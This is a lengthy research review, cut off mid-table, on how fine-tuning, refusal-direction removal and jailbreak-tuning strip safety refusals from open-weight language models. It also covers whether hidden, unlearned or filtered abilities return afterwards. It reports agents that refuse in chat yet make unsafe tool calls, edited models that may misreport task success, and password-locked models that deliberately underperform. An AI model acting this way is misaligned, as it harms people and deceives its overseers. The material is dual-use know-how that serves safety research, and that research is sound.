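*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the share that got a 5. Fine-tuning on only ten harmful examples raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8% in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own service. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, ten examples raised it from 0.3% to 50.0%, and 50 examples raised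 it to 80.3%.

They kept the test instructions out of the training data, but they did not leave out any categories. Ten examples can hardly cover 11 categories, so some of the effect probably carried over from one category to another. The experiment wasn't designed to measure how much.

### Training on a single request

The clearest recent evidence comes from *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, each on a single request for misinformation. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded detailed compliance, without supplying an answer to copy. Microsoft (2026), where the researchers work, points out that the request doesn't mention violence, illegal activity or explicit content.

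They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, whose requests fall into 44 categories. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 13% of the requests before the training and 93% after it. The increase extended across a broad range of categories, including ones far removed from misinformation, and the other models showed similar patterns. Most of the trained models scored within a few percent of the originals on six general tests.

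Task-specific training does not easily explain this. A request for misinformation contains no chemistry and no instructions for theft, so whatever the model wrote about those subjects came from what it already knew. The reward for detail may have taught it to write longer and more specific answers in general, but that affects style more than knowledge. The simplest explanation is that the model's refusals of different kinds of request depend partly on the same parameters, so training against one kind of refusal weakens the others.

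How far the compliance spread depends on the test, though. These are the shares of harmful requests that gpt-oss-20b answered successfully according to each test's own scoring. The last column is for a published version of the model from which someone had removed the refusal direction:

| Test | Original | Trained on one request | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 13% | 93% | 70% |
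| AdvBench | 0% | 94% | 98% |
| HarmBench | 0% | 96% | 98% |
| JailbreakBench | 0% | 91% | 96% |
| StrongREJECT | 0% | 46% | 18% |

On AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both changed models appear to comply with almost every request, and the edited model scores slightly higher. Both score much lower on StrongREJECT, where the edited model is far behind. StrongREJECT gives credit only for specific and convincing answers, so many answers may have complied without being much use. The models may also have refused more of its questions, which differ from those in the other tests. The overall scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

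In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested more models and methods, but did not test whether the effect spreads from one category of request to another. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five that other researchers had trained to resist it. For each model and method, they searched for the settings that gave the highest StrongREJECT score, on a scale from 0 to 1, without lowering the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10%. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one method. In a smaller trial, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.88 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93.

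These figures describe what a persistent attacker could get, because Hossain and colleagues chose the settings using the same score they report. That is the right approach for judging a defense, but it is less useful for learning how far compliance spreads, since the search favors whatever works on those particular questions. *TamperBench* shows that the 2023 results were not limited to a few old models with weak safety training, and that the defenses researchers have since proposed did not reliably prevent them.

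### Harmless training data

Harmless examples can also remove refusals, though the size of the effect varies widely. In one experiment, Qi and colleagues wrote ten harmless conversations that trained the model to put obedience first. The share of answers with the top harmfulness rating rose from 0% to as much as 87.3% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% in Llama 2. In effect, the training left out all 11 categories. The test used the same framing as the training, which probably contributed to the rise, but that framing had not worked on the original models.

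Those ten conversations were an attack, although each one looked innocent. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary data sets meant to improve how well models follow instructions. The effect was smaller but still substantial. With Alpaca, a popular data set, the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama 2.

Task-specific training is a poor explanation for why a model trained on Alpaca starts answering questions about fraud and malware, because the dataset isn't made up of lessons in either.

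After harmless fine-tuning, both models became more compliant with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with requests in the other categories. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training or the pretraining data may have covered some categories better than others. An average over categories can hide how compliant a model is in the category an attacker cares about.

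In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that training on only 100 harmless examples raised the share of unsafe answers from near 0% to as much as 85.7%. Earlier work had blamed examples that push the model's parameters in a direction that conflicts with safety, so they compared examples with the most conflict, examples with the least and a random selection. All three weakened safety by about the same amount. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by about 10%, so the model lost far more of its refusals than of its knowledge.

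A small number of safety examples brought the refusals back, which is more evidence that the fine-tuning had not erased much. Guo and colleagues seem to have done the safety training themselves in the models they studied most closely, so it may have been easier to undo than a large developer's.

Other experiments show much smaller effects, which vary with the model and the test. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* mainly studies specially prepared harmless data, but it includes fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data as a comparison. The table gives the percentage of safe responses before and after this ordinary fine-tuning. HEx-PHI is the set of instructions that Qi and colleagues created.

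| Model | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.4 → 88.5 | 92.1 → 79.4 | 78.9 → 34.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100.0 → 96.5 | 99.4 → 92.7 | 81.4 → 66.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | 99.2 → 74.8 | 90.3 → 67.6 | 53.6 → 35.7 |

On AdvBench, Llama lost 6 points and Qwen lost 24, but on SORRY-Bench, Llama lost 44 and Qwen lost 18. Which of the two is more fragile therefore depends on the test. Gemma lost the least on every test, but it still lost about 15 points on SORRY-Bench.

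In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on six data sets, then tried three automated jailbreaks on each resulting model. The jailbreaks worked on the original model 18.8% of the time on average. Training on general instructions, engineering, law or cybersecurity had almost no effect, raising that rate by 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points, while training on two harmful data sets raised it by 23.7 and 42.9 points. Scores on general tests such as MMLU hardly changed after training on any of the six data sets.

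The rise after legal and cybersecurity training is weak evidence of a real increase in vulnerability, though Pandey and colleagues treat it as one. All the success rates for individual jailbreaks are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests a test of 80 prompts. A rise of 2.5 points would then mean that a jailbreak succeeded on two more prompts. The contrast with the harmful data sets is too large to dismiss as a difference of a few prompts.

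LoRA may be part of the reason for the small effect. Guo and colleagues found that models lost fewer refusals early on with LoRA than when all the parameters were trained, although this protection weakened as the amount of data grew. Qi and colleagues trained all of Llama 2's parameters in their main experiments. But the studies also used different models, data and tests, and nobody has varied these one at a time across the studies.

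Fine-tuning on harmful data removes refusals more reliably than fine-tuning on harmless data. In *TamperBench*, the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.35 on StrongREJECT after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after the malicious methods, even though the search had picked the most damaging settings for both. Accidental loss of refusals is common enough that companies that fine-tune models have reason to check for it, but an attacker would not want to depend on it.

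### Compliance without useful answers

These experiments support the view that willingness to comply spreads widely, often from very little training. They provide much less evidence about whether the answers are any good. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a refusal detector and a harmfulness classifier disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 responses, or about 11%.

Hossain and colleagues give an example of a model that became more willing to answer harmful requests but much less capable. When they sought the highest StrongREJECT score without limiting lost ability, fine-tuning lowered an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%. Most questions on that test have ten options, so 18% is not far above guessing. The model looked very dangerous by its StrongREJECT score, but almost any other model of its size would have been more useful to someone who wanted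 help with a difficult attack.

In some of their other results, tampered chat versions of Llama 3 generally scored higher on StrongREJECT than tampered base versions. The chat versions seem to have scored higher because they wrote better answers. The two refused at similar rates, so a count of refusals would not have shown the difference.

Yang and colleagues had two people rate the fine-tuned Llama's answers to questions from the three categories it had not trained on. They judged 76% of the answers extremely harmful and 18% very harmful, so the model did more than just agree to help. But the raters judged only how harmful the answers were, and nobody tested whether the instructions worked. That matters a great deal for malware, since code that doesn't run is useless to an attacker, but hardly at all for hate speech, because the text itself does the harm.

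Most of these studies use general tests to check for lost ability, and a model that keeps its scores on those tests is probably not badly damaged. Hossain and colleagues found that when a model's MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, its scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions usually fell by that much too, so a single exam can roughly indicate broad damage.

Russinovich and colleagues combine the two kinds of measurement by multiplying the share of successful harmful answers by the share of general ability that the model kept. This resembles the formula for the success rate, except that they measure general ability on tasks other than the harmful ones. A model that answered 90% of harmful requests and kept all of its general ability would score 0.9 even if it couldn't break into a computer.

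## Experiments with abilities that were hidden, unlearned or never taught

If an ordinary chat model gives useful answers after someone removes its refusals, outsiders still can't tell whether it already had the ability, because they seldom know exactly what it had learned before. Some researchers avoid this problem by controlling what the model knows. They hide an ability, try to delete it, or keep it out of the training data. Then they train the model on something else and test whether the ability appears.

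A little training on other material might bring out an ability that is already in the weights, but a model that lacks the ability needs training in the subject itself. An attacker who wants help with a task that the safety removal didn't cover faces the same problem as these researchers, so their experiments indicate which abilities safety removal could bring out.

### Hidden abilities

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models that do a task well only when the prompt contains a password. They note that when fine-tuning undoes safety training, it isn't always clear whether the fine-tuning uncovered an ability or reintroduced it. A password-locked model is known to have the ability already, because it does the task well when given the password.

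They say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well, and that a reasonable prompt doesn't supply the ability itself. If the ability is translating French words, for example, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French-English dictionary into the prompt is not.

For programming, they built the locked model in three steps:

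1. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter coding model from the company DeepSeek on GPT-4's solutions to programming problems. This gave them a strong model.
2. They fine-tuned Pythia, a much weaker model with 1 billion parameters, to imitate the strong one. It did this badly.
3. They trained the original DeepSeek model to give the strong model's answers when the prompt contained the password and the weak model's answers when it didn't.

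Writing x for a problem and p for the password, the training data in the last step is

{(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(p + x + p, strong answer to x)}

The finished model has the skill of a 7-billion-parameter model but normally performs like one with 1 billion. Greenblatt and colleagues did the same for competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU. They used separate problems for locking, unlocking and testing, so a model could not pass the test by repeating answers it had seen.

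They then tried to unlock the models without the password by fine-tuning them on good answers. On tasks that call for long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer carries little information and is easy to memorize. With enough examples, the models became nearly as accurate without the password as with it on every task except explaining mistakes in code. The example answers for that task were probably worse than those the model could already produce.

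The quality of the examples mattered on the other tasks too. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B itself but often stayed far below their accuracy with the password. Training on more of these examples didn't close the gap. A low score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that an ability is missing, especially if the examples were poor.

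One of their experiments is close to the stricter test described earlier, in which a model learns to refuse two subjects and then regains its willingness through training on only one. They fine-tuned locked models on 512 good answers from one part of the locked problems, then averaged accuracy across all parts. In mathematics, training on one topic or one level of difficulty worked as well as training on a mixture of them all. On MMLU it usually worked, but results varied by subject. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, training on good answers to one kind of problem also unlocked the other.

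The effect even extended to abilities locked with different passwords, although these locks were already weaker. Five hundred programming solutions are unlikely to teach a model much competition mathematics, so its mathematical skill must have come mostly from earlier training. The result is therefore an example of transfer, though on harmless tasks.

An important exception was training on a subject that had not been part of the locking, which was not very effective even though the poor performance had spread to new subjects. Showing a model good answers where it had learned to give bad ones seems to help a lot in unlocking it. The equivalent for safety removal is training on a kind of request the model refuses, such as fraud, rather than on ordinary office work. This fits the finding that harmful examples remove refusals more reliably than harmless ones.

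Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can write good answers but a program can identify them. In each round of one version, the model produced 640 answers, the program picked the best 64, and the model trained on those. Fifty rounds recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining mistakes.

Reinforcement learning worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia and so gave few correct answers to reward. It could not unlock a model trained to produce random text without the password at all, because a reward for success can't strengthen a skill that the model never shows. The same limit probably applies to attack tasks with many steps.

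### Does a password lock resemble safety training?

Safety training and the lock are both usually added late to a model that already has the ability, and both make its behavior depend on the prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues worried that a lock added by fine-tuning might be unusually shallow, so they also built small models that were locked from the start of training.

These models had 18 million parameters and learned to apply simple functions to four digits. One function might turn 1 6 1 8 into 0 9 0 7, and another might turn that into 0 0 7 9. Without the password, 16 of the 32 functions left the digits unchanged. Models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning. Developers mostly add safety training late, so in this respect it resembles locking by fine-tuning, which took less data to undo.

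In other respects, the comparison probably makes safety removal look more powerful than it is. The locked models were trained intensively on the hidden skill, using strong answers to the same kinds of problem as the test, and this training continued while they learned the lock. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the skill more prominent than a naturally hidden one, and so easier to bring out. A chat model's pretraining may include a good deal about break-ins, but its safety training doesn't reward it for carrying one out well.

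Locked models also differ from safety-trained models in the behavior that has to be undone, because they attempt the task and do it badly instead of declining. Unlocking therefore raises competence, while safety removal mainly raises compliance. Recovering a skill from a model that has learned to make mistakes is arguably more impressive than recovering it from one that has learned to refuse. However, the locked models only had to write one answer to each problem, so their success doesn't show whether a model can sustain a long attack.

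The password experiments show that fine-tuning on one subject can unlock skill in another, with far too few examples to teach it. They don't measure how often this happens with harmful knowledge, and studies of unlearning offer more direct evidence on that question.

### Unlearned abilities

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. If it works, an attacker who overcomes the model's refusals still can't get that knowledge from it. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the knowledge is gone.

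The researchers used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks, which includes 1,273 biology questions. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. They counted the option letter to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, even if it would have declined to answer in conversation.

Researchers compared three protections on Zephyr, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. RMU disrupts the model's internal activity on hazardous subjects. NPO trains the model away from unwanted answers. DPO, a common preference optimization method, served as an example of safety training. It taught the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer on hazardous questions.

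Łucki and colleagues then fine-tuned each protected model with LoRA on ten examples from the "retain set", material that unlearning is supposed to leave intact. This set is designed to contain none of the knowledge being tested. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions, and the last column shows the share of the lost accuracy that fine-tuning restored.

| Protection | Original model | After protection | After ten examples | Loss recovered |
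|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning) | 64.4% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO (unlearning) | 64.4% | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO (safety training) | 64.4% | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

With 1,000 examples from the retain set, all three models recovered fully. Ten examples changed their scores on MMLU by less than two points.

A rough calculation shows why teaching can't explain this. Suppose the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. Then

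accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4

An accuracy of 29.9% gives k = 6.5%, and 61.6% gives k = 48.8%. The RMU model therefore went from answering about 80 of the 1,273 questions without guessing to answering about 620. Ten short texts could not teach over 500 answers even if they covered the right subject, which these did not, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

The ten "unrelated" examples came from a neighboring field, though, since the retain set for biology covers general biology. This hardly affects the conclusion that the knowledge was still there, but it does limit what the result shows about how far an attacker's training data could be from the target.

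Łucki and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on five examples of the hazardous material itself. Accuracy rose to 62.4% for RMU, 57.3% for DPO and 47.4% for NPO. The RMU and DPO results were about the same as with ten harmless examples, and the NPO result was lower. If the models had been relearning the subject from nothing, hazardous material should have helped much more than harmless material.

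Some of their other methods involved no training. Removing certain directions from the RMU model's internal activity raised its accuracy to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. The other two models recovered less, reaching 45.1% and 50.7%. Deleting between 0.9% and 2.4% of the weights raised accuracy by at least 10 points under every protection. Deleting weights can't add facts to a model, so the knowledge behind the recovered answers must already have been there. In May 2026, researchers reported that models defended specifically against harmful fine-tuning still gave harmful answers after changes that involved no training.

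The DPO result is the most relevant to safety removal. That model had learned to refuse questions about hazardous biology, and training it on harmless biology was enough to recover most of its knowledge of the subject. This counts as transfer because the training didn't cover the harmful questions. The result also shows that a test can badly underestimate what a safety-trained model knows. Before this training, the model scored near chance, even though it only had to pick a letter and refusals should not have affected the score. Łucki and colleagues had trained it to reject correct answers, and it apparently learned to avoid them on multiple-choice questions too.

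The result is limited because the safety training covered only the subjects in the test, whereas a developer's own training covers many kinds of request. Cybersecurity scores had also fallen much less than biology scores, so their recovery was too erratic to interpret. The test was multiple-choice, and choosing the right answer is a small part of what a person planning an attack would need.

Other researchers got similar results around the same time. Łucki and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hu and coauthors (not the LoRA paper), which found that fine-tuning can reverse unlearning. They also cite Deeb and Roger, who fine-tuned models on some of the unlearned facts and recovered others not directly connected to them. This worked against RMU and two other unlearning methods. The result closely matches the password experiments, in which unlocking one subject also unlocked another.

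Later work hasn't found a method of this kind that holds up well. *Deep Ignorance* includes tests of circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal activity when it represents a chosen subject. An earlier comparison had found it the most resistant to tampering. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it, and adding another form of defensive training didn't prevent this. The study also reviews earlier defenses and concludes that attackers can consistently undo them within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, often far fewer. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, based on a small batch of text.)

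### Knowledge that was never taught

In its main experiment, *Deep Ignorance* trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The baseline model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, the paper filtered out text on biology that could help someone make a biological weapon and trained for longer on the rest, so that every model saw the same amount of text. Any difference between the models should therefore come from the content of the training text rather than the amount.

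The filter first checked every document against a list of technical terms, and over 90% passed. A small classifier, trained partly on documents that experts had labeled, then judged the rest. In the stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document the term list had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. This removed a lot of harmless text about biology, but general test scores didn't noticeably drop. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

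The filtered models scored close to chance on the WMDP biology questions when no answer options were listed. They did better when the options were included, possibly because a model can learn multiple-choice tricks that require little knowledge of the subject.

Fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia text left their biology scores unchanged. The same kind of text had brought the knowledge back in the models protected by circuit breaking, which suggests that circuit breaking had only hidden the knowledge, while the filtered models lacked it. Training on unrelated text is thus a fairly easy way to check whether a developer has removed an ability or only suppressed it.

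Next they tried to teach the filtered models hazardous biology by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject. The models improved but still scored well below the unfiltered one. Łucki and colleagues, by contrast, had recovered most of the knowledge with ten examples unrelated to the subject. The two studies used different models and versions of the test, but these differences can hardly explain such a large gap.

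Three hundred million tokens is a lot of text to collect about one dangerous subject, but it is only about 0.05% of each model's original training data. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that anyone able to run 100 training steps could probably run thousands, and that a few thousand more would cost little. The researchers expect good data to be harder to get than the compute. WMDP reports spending over $200,000 on its data and questions, which are fairly harmless stand-ins for the real subject.

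An easier way around the filter is to put the missing information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

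The filtered models lacked certain facts, but they could still read a scientific text and answer questions about it. That general ability worked on hazardous biology as soon as someone provided the facts. If a filtered model's safety training were removed, it would comply with harmful requests and could reason about them, but it would still need to get the missing facts from somewhere else.

Members of the team have drawn different conclusions from the study. In a statement from the University of Oxford, Stephen Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This is too strong, since the models did improve with training and could use information in the prompt. The lead researcher, Kyle O'Brien, has become more pessimistic. He writes that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models and worries that the paper's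 picture was "too rosy" (O'Brien, 2026).

Their disagreement is largely about how much a model helps someone who already has the documents. In 2025, O'Brien thought it helped little, because a person with a search tool could read the documents themselves. By autumn 2026, he had changed his mind. He notes that he gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments, even though he knows how to program. An attacker with the right papers might similarly get a lot of help from a model that had never seen them in training. This seems right to me for capable models in general, but the size of the effect will depend on how much of the work is reading and planning rather than manual laboratory work.

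A commenter on O'Brien's account of the study raised a different objection, that a model that knows enough chemistry and biology might work out a missing fact from general principles, especially if the attacker asks for it indirectly. In the commenter's view, developers could prevent that only by weakening the reasoning that makes the model useful. The commenter conceded that language models had been poor at working out facts this way, but doubted that this would last.

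*Deep Ignorance* can't settle the question, because its 6.9-billion-parameter models reason far less well than current large ones. They also had no training in following instructions, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the public WMDP biology test. By the guessing formula above, that model could answer only about a third of the questions without guessing. A larger model trained on far more text might learn hazardous facts from the few documents a filter misses, or deduce them from the rest of its training text.

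### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

Hacking is a harder subject to filter, because much of the skill it takes is ordinary programming. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results from the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

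| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking data | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot made the two versions after noticing that the model's hacking ability rose steadily as post-training grew. The company traced the rise to security material in the data for mid-training (a stage between pretraining and post-training) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the released model, it removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

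The version with the hacking data solved 57.2 percentage points more of the tasks than K3 did, and the released version solved 47.7 points more, so about 83% of the improvement remained after the filtering. But the released version failed twice as many tasks, 19% compared with 9.5%. When scores are this close to the top, a real loss of skill can look small in percentage points, so a harder test might have shown a larger effect.

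The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is more informative, because they apparently differed mainly in the security data. K3 also had much less post-training, so its low score doesn't show how much general coding practice alone contributes. Still, the most natural reading is that a model can become much better at hacking by becoming better at programming. An incomplete filter could also explain part of the improvement, since it is hard to separate lessons in debugging from lessons in security.

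K3.1 Pro is an imperfect example of a model that was never taught to hack. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a post-trained version of K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks. The company filtered the data it added, but the new training could still build on whatever K3 had already learned about security. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, filtered the data from the start of training.

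Whether the filtering succeeded depends on its purpose. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes the company as saying it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that extend the frontier of hacking ability. Moonshot says the best closed models are still ahead, so a model that solves 81% of the tasks can meet that goal. The filtering fails if the goal is to keep hacking ability from people who download the weights. O'Brien calls the results "pretty weak" and thinks the headlines about curbed hacking ability missed this.

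### Facts and skills

The results may differ because filtering works better on facts than on skills. A rare fact appears in few documents, so a developer can remove the fact by removing those documents. A model learns to program from an enormous number of harmless documents and exercises, and it can apply that skill to an attack without having seen many attacks.

*Deep Ignorance* similarly distinguishes knowledge from propensities, such as a tendency to produce toxic text or to attempt harmful requests. The researchers suspect that filtering training data works on scientific knowledge because that knowledge is precise and comes from few documents, whereas a propensity requires no precise knowledge. In their tests, models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful content were not consistently harder to tamper with than unfiltered ones. Hacking skill fits neither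 category neatly, because it takes some precise knowledge but also a lot of general reasoning about code.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best, because the two cases differ in much more than their subject. One team filtered all the training data of small models, and the other filtered the later training data of a model several hundred times larger. The biology test mostly required recalling facts, while Moonshot's test, as Maier describes it, gave the model the program's source code and a short hint.

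That last difference may matter most, because a model that can read the source code doesn't have to remember the flaw. Similarly, the filtered biology models didn't have to remember a fact when they could read the abstract. In both cases, the model did well on subjects filtered out of its training data when the test supplied the information. The difference between the biology and hacking results could therefore partly depend on whether the models had to answer from memory or could work from documents.

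A better experiment would filter security material out of a model's training from the beginning, then test both its recall of known flaws in particular programs and its ability to find flaws in code it can read. If facts and skills do differ, the model should do poorly on the first test but still fairly well on the second. If it did poorly on both, Moonshot's result would look more like the effect of filtering too late or too little. The same experiment in biology would need to test practical planning as well as factual knowledge.

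If an attack depends mainly on programming and persistence, a model with its refusals removed will already have most of the necessary skill, because its developer taught it deliberately for customers who want the same skill. Many attacks also require rare facts, but a model with a search tool may be able to look them up.

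## Tests on attack tasks absent from the training data

The most direct test for transfer is to remove a model's refusals, give it an attack task that was not used in the removal, and check whether the attack works. Checking whether an attack works is hard to do safely, so most researchers have used simulated settings or had a language model judge the result. Some models in these studies would help with much of the attack even before the removal, so the removal can explain only part of their success.

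### Agents edited with chat requests

In October 2024, Lermen and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models and tested them as agents. They calculated the direction from chat requests, so the edit involved no tools, multi-step tasks or harmful answers. The agents could search the web, read pages, open files, and use simulated versions of email and cryptocurrency payments.

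The 28 harmful tasks included writing a phishing email, finding a password in someone's files and bribing a senator. Another 24 tasks were harmless, such as checking a fact or finding out where to send a donation.

| Model and tasks | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, 28 harmful tasks | 18 completed, 7 refused | 26 completed, 0 refused |
| 8B, 28 harmful tasks | 18 completed, 3 refused | 26 completed, 0 refused |
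| 70B, 24 harmless tasks | 21 completed | 19 completed |
| 8B, 24 harmless tasks | 22 completed | 19 completed |

For both models, refusals and other failures on the harmful tasks fell from 10 to 2. If the edit had no effect, a difference that large would occur only about 2% of the time. The small drop on harmless tasks could easily be due to chance.

The unmodified models already completed 18 of the 28 tasks, so most of this ability did not depend on removing safety training. Yet when Lermen and colleagues made the same 28 requests in chat, without tools, both models refused every one, as did the 405-billion-parameter version. The edited agent completed 26 tasks, so the edit added 8 successes. Comparing the agent's results with the chat refusals would wrongly attribute all 26 to the edit.

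Greater willingness to attempt tasks can explain about 6 of the 8 additional tasks that the 70B model completed after its safety training was removed. The original model attempted 21 tasks and completed 18, or 86%. At that rate, it would have completed 24 if it had attempted all 28, close to the 26 that the modified model completed.

The same calculation gives too low a figure for the 8B model. It refused only 3 tasks and completed 18 of the other 25, so it should have completed about 20 if it had attempted them all. (A caption in the paper says it refused most of the harmful tasks, but the results list only 3 refusals.) The edit presumably didn't make it more skilled, because its score on harmless tasks fell. Some of its earlier failures may have been refusals that weren't counted, since Lermen and colleagues looked only at each agent's final answer.

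The scoring might also be responsible. A program checked the outcome of some tasks, such as whether a payment had arrived, but for others the only evidence was the agent's own report of success. An edit that makes a model more compliant could also make it more likely to report success when instructed to.

The simulation made some tasks much easier than they sound. In the bribery task, the senator's mailbox sent the same reply whatever the agent wrote, so the agent had to send an email, read the reply and make a payment, but didn't have to persuade anyone. Almost any model that can do the harmless tasks could do this, which may be why the 8B model scored as high as one nearly nine times its size.

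The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary skill with tools also works on simple harmful tasks, and that an edit based on chat requests can make an agent more willing to attempt them. It is weak evidence about difficult attacks, and even for simple tasks like those tested, 26 successes out of 28 are compatible with a true success rate of about 77% to 98%.

### Agents that comply without any removal

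Lermen and colleagues used a system prompt telling the models that no rules applied to them. The prompt had no effect in chat, but it may have made the unmodified agents more compliant. It is unlikely to be the main reason the unmodified models complied more as agents than in chat, because later studies found the same gap in other models.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open-weight models matched requests with and without tools, in finance, healthcare, education and law. They used fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it requested protected data. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 refused 75% of the harmful requests in chat. When given tools, it made an unsafe call for 52% of the requests it had refused. That share was 23% for Llama 3.1 70B and 10% for a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, partly because the Cohere model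 seldom used tools at all.

Larger models were not consistently safer or less safe. The requests with tools also named the tools, so this difference in wording may explain some of the gap. Nobody ran the tool calls, so these figures measure willingness and provide little information about competence.

Leading models have the same problem. Across six of them, *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) counts 219 cases in which a model refused in text but still attempted a forbidden tool call, even though its system prompt stressed safety. This is probably in large part because developers do much of their safety training and testing on written answers.

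Agents that operate a whole computer or phone can be even less cautious. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) reports that open-source models controlling a phone almost never refused misuse tasks. In *SEAM* (2026), open-weight and flagship models took the harmful action in 17.5% to 51.9% of cases when they reasoned first and in 70.9% to 91.6% when they didn't. They completed at least 91.8% of the harmless versions, so they were capable of the work. But the danger in these tasks was visible only on the screen, and some of the models may not have noticed it.

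If an open-weight agent already attempts most harmful tasks, an attacker who removes its refusals gains only the remaining ones, which may be the most severe. The right baseline for an agent study is therefore the unmodified model with the same tools.

Editing out chat refusals doesn't always make an agent more willing, either. Gupta and colleagues removed a direction calculated from chat requests and measured how often the models then called a tool. The rate rose in some models and fell in others, by about 5 to 22 percentage points. Their edit may have been less effective than the one in the Llama study, since it made two of the five models refuse more often in chat.

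### Two removal methods compared on attacks

Halloran (2026) gives the fullest comparison of removal methods in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*. He tested three ordinary chat models and three related reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. All six were open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

He made two modified versions of each model, one by removing the refusal direction and the other by jailbreak-tuning. Jailbreak-tuning here meant training a LoRA adapter on a data set of 98% harmless text and 2% harmful requests with compliant answers.

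Halloran then gave the models two kinds of attack task. In the first, the model had to write jailbreaks to make a second model comply with harmful requests. It had up to 20 tries at each of 200 goals, and a third model scored the results. He ran this against two targets, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, which gives twelve comparisons for each removal method. The second kind was a set of 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each answer would help.

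Neither method trained the models to write jailbreaks. The cyberattack requests may overlap with the training data, however, because the harmful examples came from a general collection that could have included some about computer crime.

The table gives the results for three of the six models, in percent. The refusal rates are for StrongREJECT.

| Model | Version | Refusals | Jailbreaks against Llama | Jailbreaks against Qwen | Help with cyberattacks |
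|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Original | 99.4 | 47.9 | 41.4 | 67.7 |
| | Direction removed | 38.7 | 65.0 | 70.8 | 98.0 |
| | Jailbreak-tuned | 24.6 | 42.7 | 58.2 | 97.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 98.4 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 98.1 |
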